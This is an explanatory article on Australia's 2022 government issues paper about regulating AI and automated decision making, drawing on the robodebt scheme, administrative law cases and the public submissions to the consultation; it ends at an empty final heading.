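# Australia's 2022 issues paper on automated decision making and AI regulation

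## Why the paper was written and how the consultation ran

*Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022) is an issues paper, an early consultation document that sets out problems and asks questions without proposing reforms. Its subject is how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decision making. The Digital Technology Taskforce in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wrote it and opened it for public comment on 17 March 2022. Most of its ten questions were about how regulation could help or hinder the uptake of AI and automated decision making. The Taskforce planned to publish a discussion paper on possible reforms in the second half of the year, but the government behind the project lost a federal election before then.

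### Automated decision making and robodebt

The issues paper defines automated decision making (ADM) as using technology to carry out all or part of a decision process. The technology ranges from a fixed formula that checks whether someone meets objective criteria to a machine-learning model that learns how to decide instead of following steps written by a programmer. A system may make the decision itself, recommend one to an official, guide the official through the relevant law, give a preliminary assessment, or collect facts that someone relies on later. In New South Wales, for example, software checks roadside photographs of drivers for mobile phones, discards those that show none and passes the rest to a human reviewer.

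Most government ADM is simpler than that. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a later consultation paper, describes most federal (Commonwealth) ADM as relatively simple rules-based systems, such as one that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation.

The scheme popularly called robodebt, the best-known Australian case of ADM going wrong, was simple in this way. The federal welfare agency ran it between July 2015 and November 2019 to find and recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods. The robodebt system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and inferred an overpayment where the average was higher than what the person had reported at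 the time. As Justice Murphy (2021) pointed out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, so an average is unlikely to match what they earned in any particular fortnight.

In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The tax office has only her annual total, $13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $500 each, so she wrongly appears to have concealed $500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

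Before raising a debt, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income information by a set date. If the reply was missing or insufficient, the system treated the averaged figure as true. In practice, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Murphy noted that many had great difficulty finding these records. The Commonwealth could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors.

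By Murphy's figures, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion (in Australian dollars, as throughout) against about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. In November 2019 it conceded in a test case that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and the next year it began paying the money back. On 11 June 2021 Murphy approved the settlement of a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, one of the people the scheme had pursued. The Commonwealth agreed to pay $112 million on top of the refunds, and the court declared that decisions based solely on averaged tax data had not been valid. Murphy called the affair "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

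The evidence on that last point has since changed. A royal commission uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers did not have in 2021. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the orders approving the first settlement and approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million. According to Beach, the Commonwealth had kept the scheme running despite legal advice that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. About 125,000 people had registered to claim, according to SBS, the public broadcaster. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money that the Commonwealth had no right to demand.

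The decisions were declared invalid in 2021 because they relied on averaging without other evidence, not because a computer made them. An official who did the same sum on a calculator would have made an equally invalid decision, and federal law had allowed computer programs to make social security decisions since 2001. But the computer could repeat one bad inference hundreds of thousands of times, with nobody looking at the individual case before the letter went out.

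The Taskforce published the issues paper nine months after the first robodebt settlement. The paper lists social security among the portfolios already using automated decision making but doesn't mention robodebt.

### Administrative law and merits review

A private lender that automates its loan approvals has to comply with privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law. A government agency that automates a decision also has to comply with administrative law, which holds government decision makers to account. The issues paper groups the requirements of administrative law into four categories. The procedure has to be fair, with a hearing for the person affected and an impartial decision maker. The decision needs proper legal authority and has to take account of the relevant considerations and no others. The agency has to be able to give reasons. Where appropriate, there has to be a way to have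 the decision reviewed.

In judicial review, a court decides whether a decision was lawful. A lawful decision can still fail merits review, in which someone else in the agency or an outside tribunal reconsiders the case and decides whether the decision was the correct or preferable one.

These protections apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision, as the Attorney-General's Department confirms. On paper, robodebt's targets had every protection they needed. The debt letters told them about their right to merits review, and some used it. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, then the main federal merits-review body, had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The Commonwealth neither stopped the practice nor appealed to a court to settle the question, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years. Murphy thought doing either would have avoided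 the hardship and distress that so many people suffered.

Merits review corrects one decision at a time, and only for people who ask. That is tolerable when officials also decide one case at a time and make different mistakes. It works much less well when one error in a system's design affects many cases and the agency is free to treat each tribunal loss as a one-off. So existing law may not be enough, even though it already covers automated decisions.

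### The strategy behind the paper

The government set up the Taskforce in December 2019 as an economic policy measure, aiming to make Australia a world-leading digital economy by 2030 (Bushell-Embling, 2019, *Govt establishes Digital Technology Taskforce*). The Taskforce was to find ways to get the most benefit from digital technology while limiting its harms, and to coordinate agencies working on separate parts of the problem. Its members came from seven departments, including the Treasury, Home Affairs and the Attorney-General's Department. It was due to run until mid-2021, but issued the paper on ADM most of a year after that.

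In 2021 the government had turned the 2030 ambition into a Digital Economy Strategy, which aimed to make Australia "a top 10 digital economy and society" by that date. Its three pillars were the foundations for digital growth, capability in emerging technologies, and a set of priority areas for investment. Regulation was part of the foundations. The issues paper argues that modern rules increase adoption by giving businesses certainty and the public confidence, and it likens the project to the government's existing Deregulation Agenda. The Taskforce also asked about risk and vulnerable groups, but the purpose of the consultation was growth, which would have seemed an odd starting point to a reader who came to the paper from the robodebt litigation.

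The Taskforce also planned to use responses to the paper to help develop a "Digital Age Policy Framework", a set of principles and guidance for all future digital regulation. The framework was to have its own consultation in the second half of 2022. AI and ADM were the first topic in a longer programme planned by the government.

### The earlier work

The Taskforce said it would build on earlier reviews rather than repeat them. There were many, and they recommended different approaches.

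Australia's AI Ethics Principles, from 2019, are the mildest. The eight principles are wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Several overlap with administrative law. Contestability, for instance, means that people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge its use or results. The principles also cover private companies, which administrative law mostly does not, but they are voluntary.

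The Australian Human Rights Commission, a statutory body, called for considerably more in its 2021 report *Human Rights and Technology*. It recommended that government be required to carry out a human rights impact assessment before introducing a new AI system to make administrative decisions. People would be told when AI had been used in a decision about them, would have a stronger right to reasons, and could take any AI-informed administrative decision to independent merits review. For business, the Commission recommended only that government encourage companies to assess human rights impacts and notify people about AI decisions affecting them. It also proposed a moratorium on biometric technology, such as facial recognition, in high-risk decisions until better safeguards existed.

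The Commission's main institutional proposal was an AI Safety Commissioner. According to the issues paper, this office would give expert advice to government and the private sector, help existing regulators adapt, and monitor how Australians and others were using AI. It would not have replaced those regulators. The Taskforce described the Commission's recommendations without accepting or rejecting any of them, which is normal for an issues paper but left readers unsure how much of the report the government might still adopt.

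The third piece of earlier work, a review of the Privacy Act 1988, was unfinished. The Attorney-General's Department had begun it in 2020, after the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms. In a discussion paper, the department asked whether organisations should have to be open about using personal information in automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Comments closed on 10 January 2022, two months before the Taskforce opened its own consultation on overlapping questions about ADM, and a final report was due later that year. The review eventually led to legal changes, passed in 2024, that require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in certain automated decisions. That duty starts on 10 December 2026, according to MLex's *Australian privacy regulator consults on automated decision-making guidance*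 (2026).

The other forerunners on the Taskforce's list were the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies on automated decision making, the OECD's AI principles, the AI Action Plan, the Blueprint for Critical Technologies, the Regulator Performance Guide and the Critical Technology Supply Chain Principles.

### The timetable and the election

Jane Hume, the minister for superannuation, financial services and the digital economy, announced the consultation on 18 March 2022, the day after it opened. In Treasury's *Have your say on Australia's digital economy regulation settings* (2022), Hume warned against letting "outdated regulations" deprive Australia of the benefits of AI, and cited estimates of $20 trillion for the world economy by 2030 and 1.2 million new technology jobs by 2034.

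The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's launch notice, *Consultation launched to position Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022), was a little more balanced. In it, the department acknowledged that outdated or uncertain rules can undermine existing protections and rights as well as hold back adoption. It invited comment from businesses and their advisers, from AI experts "on the regulatory barriers", from academics, and from members of the public with experience of using the technologies. The list did not name people subject to automated decisions, though they were free to respond.

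All the early notices gave 22 April as the closing date, as did *Have your say*, a law firm's briefing for clients (Park, Chang and Fan, 2022). That left a little over five weeks to respond. On 10 April, with twelve days left, Prime Minister Scott Morrison called a federal election for 21 May.

At some point after the launch, the deadline moved by four weeks, from 22 April to 20 May. The Department of Industry (2022), which inherited the consultation page, lists only the opening date and the final closing date, and neither that timeline nor the launch notices include a reason for the change. Some organisations worked to the original deadline. *Submission AI and ADM Regulation* (2022), from the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, and *Submission on Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation* (2022), from the UNSW Allens Hub, a university centre for technology law, are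 both dated 22 April. Others used the extra time. *Submission to the Department of Prime Minister and Cabinet* (2022), from CPRC, a consumer policy research centre, and *Response to Digital Technology Taskforce Issues Paper* (2022), from the Gradient Institute, a responsible AI research body, are both dated 20 May.

The election may explain the extension, though this is a guess from the dates. By convention an Australian government makes no major policy decisions during the campaign, so ministers could not have done much with the submissions before polling day, and an extra four weeks delayed the project very little. Easter also fell within the original consultation period, and respondents may simply have asked for more time. The consultation closed on a Friday, the day before the election. The promised discussion paper and the Digital Age Policy Framework then became matters for a new government.

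## What the paper argued and the ten questions it asked

### The case for clearer rules

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's issues paper argued that AI and ADM raise productivity, that other countries are investing heavily in them, and that Australia has to adopt them too if its living standards are to keep up. It said that where legislation is unclear, out of date or misunderstood, businesses and agencies may avoid automated systems because of the legal risk. The Taskforce thought these problems also weaken public trust.

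Clearer rules would then increase uptake in two ways. Firms that know their obligations can work out the cost of meeting them and invest with more confidence. People will also be more willing to accept automated systems if they think the regulation is effective, so safeguards against bias, secrecy and misuse of data can increase adoption.

The first route is plausible, though the Taskforce named no Australian law that had stopped a particular project. It asked respondents for examples, which is reasonable at this stage of a consultation. The second is less plausible, because people would have to notice the new rules, believe that they worked, and change their minds about the technology as a result. The Taskforce cited no evidence that they would. It suggested that attitudes to AI and ADM may come from a limited understanding of how they work, but someone who received a Robodebt notice based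 on averaged income could understand the calculation perfectly and trust the system less because of it.

The argument is also weaker when protection and adoption conflict. If trust matters because it leads to uptake, there is no obvious case for a safeguard that protects people but keeps a system out of use. The Taskforce mostly assumed that good regulation would both protect people and encourage adoption.

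### Definitions and examples

The issues paper defines AI as a collection of related technologies that can solve problems autonomously and perform tasks to achieve set objectives, sometimes without explicit human guidance. It also gives a narrower description, in which an AI system perceives its surroundings, learns, makes predictions, and acts by itself to control equipment or software. Software that counts the fruit in an orchard, one of the paper's examples, fits the first description but not the second, because it controls nothing. Respondents could answer the paper's questions despite this imprecision, but it would matter a good deal in a statute, where the definition would determine who had legal duties.

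ADM is broader than AI in one respect, because it includes fixed formulas such as robodebt's averaging, which was ADM but not AI. The Taskforce's five roles for automated systems (deciding, recommending, guiding an official, making a preliminary assessment and finding facts) also cover more than the final decision. Fact-finding includes bringing in data from other sources, which is where robodebt first went wrong. If a program supplies a false income figure, an official's approval of the debt at the end may not help much.

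Most of the private-sector examples have little to do with decisions about people. AI predicts the spread of bushfires, finds cracks in sewer pipes, sorts recycling and detects brain aneurysms. The paper gives no source for its figure of a more than 90 per cent reduction in fatigue-related incidents among truck drivers. Credit approval, where ADM was already common, is much closer to the legal problems discussed in the rest of the paper.

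The government examples are airport gates, tax returns and the New South Wales phone-detection cameras. At ten international airports, SmartGate compares the information on a traveller's biometric passport with immigration databases, and officials deal with anyone who does not pass. According to the Taskforce, automated processing generally gets a tax refund into someone's bank account within two weeks, compared with around ten weeks for manual processing.

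The tax comparison probably overstates the time automation saves. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) gives three processing times in *How to track the progress of your tax return* (2025): two weeks for most online returns, up to 30 days for online returns that need manual processing, and up to ten weeks for paper returns. A paper return can take seven weeks to appear in the ATO's systems. If the times were similar in 2022, the ten-week figure describes paper returns, and much of the saving came from lodging online. For online returns alone, the comparison would be between two weeks and up to 30 days.

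All three of these government examples are successes. Social security, though on the paper's list of current users, gets no example.

### Overlapping laws and the "signed" document

The first of the paper's seven issues is uncertainty and complexity. One automated system may fall under several bodies of law, and regulators may interpret similar requirements differently. The Taskforce blamed much of this overlap on sector-by-sector regulation, and thought the overlap was hardest on digital businesses that work across several sectors.

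One of its remedies was technology-neutral regulation, meaning rules that apply whatever technology someone uses. To illustrate the problem with rules that aren't neutral, the Taskforce gave the example of a law that requires a document to be "signed". Such a law may leave unclear whether an electronic signature counts, and whether it still counts if a computer applies it automatically and the person named knows the rules for signing but never sees the individual documents.

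Federal law had already answered most of the first question. Under the *Electronic Transactions Act 1999*, an electronic method can generally satisfy a signature requirement if it identifies the person, indicates their intention regarding the information, and is reliable enough for the purpose. Some uncertainty remains because the Act has exemptions. *Exemptions to the ETA*, from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that an exemption doesn't necessarily mean people must use paper, since another law may permit electronic methods, and that sometimes the only way to find out is to get legal advice.

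Automatic signing is harder because someone who approved a set of signing rules last year may have no particular intention about a document that the computer signs today. Under the Act, an automatically formed contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, but the Act has no equally general rule for every certificate or notice that an official has to sign. So the example identifies a gap, but a narrower one than the Taskforce's two questions suggest.

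The second issue, international developments, was in tension with the first. The Taskforce pointed to four examples from 2021: the European Commission's proposed AI regulation, guidance for companies from the US Federal Trade Commission, draft Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, and a joint EU–US statement supporting the OECD's principles. These range from proposed binding law to a diplomatic commitment. Australia was to keep pace with them while staying consistent with its main trading partners, but the paper doesn't indicate which partner to follow where they differ. Australia would also find it hard to lead on regulation while waiting to see what other countries do.

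### Bias and privacy

On bias, the Taskforce first suggested that automation could reduce discrimination because "a machine can only reflect the inputs provided by human users". That is at least as good a reason to expect the machine to reproduce discrimination. The Taskforce also acknowledged that algorithms can reflect their programmers' biases, and that machine-learning systems can acquire society's biases from the data they gather. It added that an online system may be unfair even if it treats every completed application alike, because someone with a disability or a poor internet connection may be unable to use it.

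The privacy discussion is short because the Attorney-General's Department was already reviewing the Privacy Act, which had 13 technology-neutral privacy principles. An automated lending system, for example, may combine what an applicant enters with de-identified information about other applicants. It can also infer things the applicant never disclosed, and some of the information may be wrong. The Taskforce noted that some other countries were extending their privacy laws to deal with ADM, but left it to the review to decide how Australia should respond.

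### Transparency

The Taskforce gave three reasons why an automated decision can be hard to explain. A neural network, a kind of machine-learning model, may combine hundreds of factors, but people are used to explanations involving fewer than ten. Even a traditional program is written in code that most people can't read, so publishing the code may help them very little. Organisations may also refuse to share the details because of intellectual property, commercial confidentiality or security.

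These reasons don't apply equally to every system. Most federal ADM is relatively simple and rules-based, so the number of factors is often no obstacle. The code needn't be an obstacle either, because an agency can describe a simple rule in ordinary language. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, can be stated in one sentence. Secrecy can make even a simple system impossible to challenge, but an agency or its supplier can choose to be less secretive.

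The issues paper records three views on how much explanation of a decision people should get. Some people want full transparency. Others think it's enough that someone can explain the decision. A third group argues that AI and ADM shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than other ways of making decisions, whose inner workings are also mostly hidden.

The Taskforce did not choose between them for private decisions. For government decisions, it set a minimum standard that an agency must be able to explain which factors it considered and how it took them into account. Otherwise the person affected may not know enough to seek a review. This standard rules out a system whose operator can report only the result, however accurate the system is on average, but it does not require the code to be published.

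This is in some tension with a remark elsewhere in the paper that individual consumers will often be better placed than government to assess the risks and benefits in their own circumstances. To do so, they need information that the Taskforce says may be unintelligible or confidential. Someone claiming a pension also can't take the claim to a competing agency.

The Taskforce also stated that automating a decision does not alter any law giving a right of review. A 2018 Federal Court of Australia case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, makes this less reassuring. A taxpayer owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered information into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it was sent. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43, including interest. The taxpayer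 borrowed money in reliance on the letter and paid on time. The tax office then said it had sent the letter in error and refused to waive most of the interest.

Two of the three judges found for the tax office. They held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never reached a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that automated systems were already making decisions in bulk without human thought and arguing that the legal idea of a decision therefore could not stay the same.

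The paper doesn't mention the case, which involved an official who used a template, not a fully automated system. The majority thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often. But if a decision needs a mental process, a computer's output may not legally be a decision, and a right to have "decisions" reviewed might not cover it. Parliament can fix this by providing that a computer's decision counts as the agency's, as some federal laws already do. Where it hasn't, people may have a right of review but find it hard to use.

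### Discretion

Many federal laws give officials discretion, and private decisions about whom to lend to or hire also involve it. The Taskforce valued discretion because applying a rule rigidly can mean ignoring strong evidence for a different outcome. It noted that courts have called the way people sometimes exercise discretion "instinctive synthesis", and said that machines could not currently do this as a human mind can.

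The phrase comes from criminal sentencing, which the paper doesn't mention. A Victorian court used it in 1975, and Australia's highest court, the High Court, endorsed the method 30 years later. According to the court's summary of that judgment, *Anthony Vasken Markarian v The Queen* (2005), a heroin user who drove for his dealer was first sentenced to two and a half years in prison. An appeal court started from a maximum penalty, made proportional deductions for factors such as his lesser role and his progress in rehabilitation, and arrived at eight years. The High Court held that so many complex factors were unsuited to this arithmetic. A majority preferred that the judge weigh everything together and arrive at a single sentence.

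The Taskforce thought machines could do roughly what the High Court had rejected as a method of sentencing, which was to apply complex weights to a list of factors. Because the Court objected to the method itself, more accurate weights would not have answered its objection.

Instinctive synthesis is an odd standard for government agencies, though. The legal academics Anderson, Bagaric and Murphy (2023) point out in *Correcting the Manifest Error That Is the Approach to Manifest Error* that judges identify the relevant factors but generally don't disclose how much weight each one carried. Critics say this makes sentencing unpredictable and inconsistent. Two older studies Anderson and colleagues cite found 229 and 292 factors relevant to sentencing, far more than the handful the Taskforce associated with traditional decisions.

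This gives some support to the view that people ask for more openness from machines than from humans, though it could equally be a reason to ask for more openness from humans. An agency that listed the factors in a decision without explaining how it balanced them would have trouble meeting the Taskforce's own minimum for explaining government decisions.

The Taskforce also thought that a system's operators would have to predict and program the relevant considerations and weightings. That describes a rules-based system, but it does not fit easily with the paper's definition of ADM, which includes models that learn how to decide. It is also out of date, because a language model in 2026 can read a case file and give an overall judgement without anyone having set the weights by hand. This might not be a lawful exercise of a discretion that Parliament gave to an official, and after *Pintarich*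 an agency would be unwise to assume that it is without clear legislation.

The Taskforce saw a possible trade-off for policy makers between efficiency and fairness. A law with simple rules and no discretion is easier to automate but handles unforeseen circumstances badly, so reducing discretion to let government automate more decisions would need careful thought. Delay also has drawbacks, and a person waiting months for an answer may reasonably prefer a quick one. The Taskforce expected unfairness to reduce trust and uptake, but thought faster decisions might increase trust. The paper's clearest limit on automation was its conclusion that it would rarely suit decisions where discretion is integral, such as whether something is in the national interest.

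Two of the government examples suggest a way to soften the trade-off, which is to let the machine decide cases only in the individual's favour and have a person look at the rest. SmartGate lets through the travellers it can match and leaves the others to officials. The phone-detection system discards photographs in which it finds no offence and sends possible offences to a person. Robodebt did the opposite and automatically found against anyone who failed to disprove the debt. The Taskforce hoped automation would free people to concentrate on complex and higher-risk cases, but it did not propose this division of labour as a rule.

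### The ten questions

In paraphrase, the Taskforce asked:

1. What are the most significant regulatory barriers to achieving the potential of AI and ADM, and what would overcome them?
2. Are there examples of overlapping or duplicated regulation that hinder adoption, and what would fix them?
3. Which federal regulatory changes would promote adoption, and what would they cost and achieve?
4. Are there examples of regulation limiting innovation with AI or ADM?
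5. Could regulation be more technology neutral?
6. Could regulators do anything to help adoption?
7. Do the risks of adoption call for new regulation or guidance?
8. Would more automated decisions harm vulnerable groups, and what would reduce the harm?
9. Are there circumstances in which AI or ADM is not appropriate?
10. Should Australia consider adopting any foreign or international approaches, and is consistency with them desirable?

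Five of the ten questions (1 to 4 and 6) are directly about barriers, innovation or adoption. Question 5 is worded more neutrally, but it arguably belongs with them because the paper treats technology-specific rules as a source of uncertainty. Questions 7 to 9 deal with risk, vulnerable groups and unsuitable uses. Question 10 could belong to either group, since a foreign model might be stricter or looser than Australian law.

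The wording of the questions, like the number on each topic, favours adoption. Question 1 assumes that significant barriers exist and question 3 that more adoption is desirable, while questions 7 to 9 each ask whether there is a problem. Digital Rights Watch and the UNSW Allens Hub objected to this framing in their submissions.

The questions also omit much of the preceding discussion. None mentions transparency, discretion, privacy or public trust, which are four of the seven issues discussed. Respondents could bring these up under risk or unsuitable uses, and the Taskforce invited them to raise additional issues. But the Taskforce did not ask how much explanation a person should get, or what should happen after an automated system has made the same mistake thousands of times.

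The Taskforce said it might propose clarifying how existing law applies, removing inconsistencies and overlaps, keeping regulation technology neutral, identifying where risks required new regulation, and sharing good practice across government and industry. Of these, only new regulation would clearly have added legal duties. The Taskforce left the details to the discussion paper planned for later in 2022.

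## What the submissions said

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet said in the issues paper that it might publish the submissions, but it apparently never did. The consultation page, *Automated decision making AI regulation issues paper* (2022), has the paper and the dates but no submissions, count or summary, and there seems to be no official count elsewhere. Any account of the responses therefore has to rely on those that respondents published themselves, in full or in summary. There are at least 13 of these, and the UNSW Allens Hub mentions another submission, from Standards Australia.

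The 13 submissions come from business groups, a consulting firm, academics, professional bodies and advocacy organisations. None is from a regulator or a member of the public adversely affected by an automated decision. Such people may have responded, but their views are not on the public record.

### Whether regulation was the barrier

Digital Rights Watch objected that the Taskforce's first four questions treated regulation as an obstacle to innovation. It accepted that AI could do immense public good, for instance by detecting diseases early, but denied that strong regulation threatened innovation of that kind. It also thought that without such regulation the Taskforce would not get the public trust it wanted.

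The UNSW Allens Hub rewrote question 1, which asked about barriers, to ask whether any legal requirements were "no longer fit for purpose" now that people use AI and ADM, and whether changing them would serve their original goals. The Hub's academics pointed out that the government could increase its use of ADM by exempting automated decisions from merits review and freedom of information law. That would count as removing a barrier under the Taskforce's wording, but they considered it a bad idea because people still need a way to correct wrong decisions just as much. They also rejected wider adoption as a goal, preferring that technology spread only where it solves a problem.

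Gradient Institute thought the main problem was a lack of systems, including regulatory ones, to stop AI and ADM from doing harm. It thought investment in research, new companies and education would do more than regulation to increase adoption.

The industry submissions were less hostile to regulation than one might expect from the Taskforce's questions. Ai Group, an association of businesses of all sizes, offered preliminary comments and wanted the Taskforce to understand the issues and their "underlying causes (if any)" before assessing the costs and benefits of any options. This demand for evidence applies to deregulation as much as to new safeguards.

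BSA (2022), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Atlassian, wanted new rules only where existing law had a demonstrated gap. It proposed judging existing law by whether it gives people the same protection when a machine makes a decision as when a person does, and whether businesses can tell how it applies to AI. Its most concrete complaint was that a 2022 law on sharing government data excluded foreign entities and, for the time being, all businesses, so AI developers could not easily use the data for training.

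The Australian Banking Association (2022) made the most developed industry case. Banks already had to follow detailed financial rules as well as general privacy law, and the association saw no need for a new general AI law unless a gap analysis found one. It complained that some laws permit any technology on paper but assume that a human makes the decision. It also criticised a proposal in the Privacy Act review to require organisations to "anonymise" data, not merely "de-identify" it, before the Act stopped applying. The association feared that firms would respond by aggregating their data, leaving less detail for AI to learn from. This is a real drawback, though losing some detail is also how a stricter privacy rule protects people.

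The submissions gave little evidence of regulation stopping particular projects. One of the best examples came from the UNSW Allens Hub, although it disliked the word "barrier". A non-profit legal centre wanted to offer legal information through an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, but worried about how this would affect its licence to practise. In *Automated Decision Making and AI Regulation Issues Paper* (2022), the consulting firm KPMG reported that financial rules requiring explainable risk models had significantly limited the use of neural networks, even where these were more accurate, but it did not name a product. The legal centre needed a clearer rule, but the financial problem is harder to solve because the safeguard itself limits adoption.

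*Automated Decision Making and AI Regulation* (2022), from the AMA, the national doctors' association, identifies no specific federal change that would promote adoption. The AMA mainly complains that privacy rules for health records differ between states and that health systems often cannot exchange data.

KPMG also had some evidence for the Taskforce's claim that regulation increases adoption by building trust. In its 2020 research, 96 per cent of Australians expected AI to be regulated, while 45 per cent disagreed that current law was enough to make AI safe and 20 per cent were ambivalent. Belief that the law was adequate was the strongest of four drivers of trust, and more than 70 per cent of people said they would be more willing to use AI with assurance mechanisms in place. However, these findings only measure what people told a survey, and people who already trust AI may also be more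 inclined to think the law is adequate.

Two legal academics, Wang and Burdon (2022), applied the trust argument to privacy law. They argued that privacy law, which some developers regard as a barrier, makes AI more trustworthy because developers who have to think about privacy work more openly and respond better to public concerns.

### The deleted gender field

Some of the uncertainty businesses complained about was real, and Gradient Institute gave the clearest example. The law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as gender, but Gradient routinely saw organisations struggle to turn that prohibition into instructions for a machine. Many removed the gender field from the data, reasoning that a model can't discriminate using information it doesn't have.

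A model can often still infer gender after the gender field is deleted. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past decisions, and its staff used to reject women more often than equally reliable men. The lender deletes gender but keeps occupation. If nearly all the nurses in the data are women and nearly all the electricians are men, the model can learn to reject nurses, continuing the earlier bias. Deleting gender also makes the problem harder to detect, because the lender can no longer easily compare approval rates for women and men.

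Gradient warned that deleting a field such as gender from the data can even increase the harm to the group the organisation wants to protect. Using gender isn't always discriminatory, and Gradient gave marketing menstrual pads as an example of a legitimate use. The UNSW Allens Hub wanted clearer discrimination law because the belief that leaving out a variable is legally "safer" could discourage organisations from testing their systems for unequal effects.

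A ban on gender data in AI systems would therefore be easy to obey but might not protect anyone. A rule about outcomes for applicants would cover the lender whatever software it used, but someone would have to define which differences in outcome are unlawful, precisely enough for a programmer to apply the definition. Gradient thought lawmakers and technical experts would have to work this out together, and expected it to take a long time.

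### Whether to regulate AI or its effects

Gradient drew the general lesson that regulation should cover how a technology interacts with the world, not its internal workings. It said the government should set the terms on which self-driving cars may use the roads, for example, but not how their makers collect training data. To find rules that would last a given number of years, Gradient suggested asking which rules, if written that many years ago, would still work today. As an exception, it said that developing a technology at all might be unacceptable if a feasible use of it carries a catastrophic risk.

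Both Gradient and the UNSW Allens Hub applied this reasoning to the European Commission's proposed AI Act. Gradient wholeheartedly supported its emphasis on managing risk but opposed targeting AI as such. The proposed Act would ban AI systems from using subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. The UNSW academics saw no reason to limit this ban to AI, since the harm is the same if someone does it by other means. They also thought high-risk activities should have risk assessments whether or not they involve AI. They attributed the narrow scope to the Commission having been asked to draft a regulation of AI.

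They didn't think perfectly technology-neutral law was possible either. A rule that cars must be "safe" covers every technology but is too vague to be effective. A rule that cars must stop within a set time looks neutral, but it disadvantages a car that takes longer to stop because its AI spots hazards sooner.

KPMG was more favourable to the European approach. It wanted an enforceable framework, a certification regime and stricter rules for high-risk uses. It noted that under the EU proposal, high-risk systems would need approval before use. It also suggested considering whether to make Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles compulsory, so that those who benefit from AI would have to prove that their systems comply.

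KPMG doubted that Australia needed a single AI Act. It argued that a complex algorithm can do harm whether or not it counts as AI, and that a separate Act might duplicate existing law. Its alternative was to adapt existing regimes and give their regulators the powers and resources to deal with AI. KPMG left the choice open, however, and also recommended a lead regulator to develop and enforce AI legislation, which is hard to reconcile with relying on existing regimes. Wang and Burdon recommended that Australia consider the EU framework in more detail for adoption.

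The objection to AI-specific law is convincing for the ban on manipulation but weaker for duties such as risk assessment, which matter more when a system makes decisions on a large scale. Simple formulas can also operate on that scale, so a law limited to AI would not have applied to robodebt, but a law covering all automated decision making would have.

### What should bind government

The Law Council of Australia (2022), which represents the legal profession, made the most detailed proposal for government. It wanted the government to begin with an audit of every current or proposed use of AI and automation in administrative decisions.

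Before an agency could automate a statutory power, Parliament would have to expressly authorise it, using standard wording. The agency would then have to assess whether the system was suitable. The Law Council asked the Taskforce to investigate whether an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured check of a system's likely effects, could be used for this step. Officials would publish the arrangement and the assessment, with enough detail for people to understand broadly how the system reached lawful decisions. Once the system was running, a team from several disciplines would audit, test and report on it.

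An agency would have to tell people when automation played a significant part in a decision about them. They could ask for reasons that a human can explain, based on a complete record of how the system reached the decision. They could also have the decision reviewed, preferably by a human within the agency, and the agency would have to tell them they could do this.

Publishing the averaging rule and the agency's assessment at the start might have stopped robodebt, because the rule was simple enough for an outside lawyer to spot the problem. Express authority would not have stopped it, because social security law already allowed automated decisions. An internal assessment alone would have been a weaker safeguard than publication, because the Commonwealth kept robodebt running despite legal advice. The Law Council's scheme would also help with the difficulty in *Pintarich*, because legislation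 would make the automated decision itself open to review.

Digital Rights Watch also wanted review and plain-language explanations, but it added a right to object to and opt out of automated decision making by government agencies. It cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as a precedent. As KPMG noted, the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as consent, while the Taskforce's definition of ADM includes partly automated decisions. An opt-out that also covered those decisions might let someone insist that an official calculate a pension by hand, which would cost money and produce the same answer.

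A right to opt out of robodebt would not have helped much if the official who took over had used the same averages. As with merits review, people would also have had to know about the right and use it. The Law Council's scheme is better in this respect because most of its duties apply whether or not anyone complains. An opt-out is more useful where a human has discretion to reach a different result. The UNSW Allens Hub came closer to this when it suggested that agencies might need to keep a manual option, and often a human who could make exceptions, for decisions involving vulnerable people, especially in social security and some immigration cases.

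The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Submission* called for organisations using AI or ADM in essential or government services to carry out a cost-benefit analysis identifying direct benefits to consumers. Even a lawful debt-recovery scheme would have difficulty meeting this test, because its main benefit goes to the taxpayer. The agency would at least have to acknowledge this before starting the scheme.

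### Decisions that machines should not make

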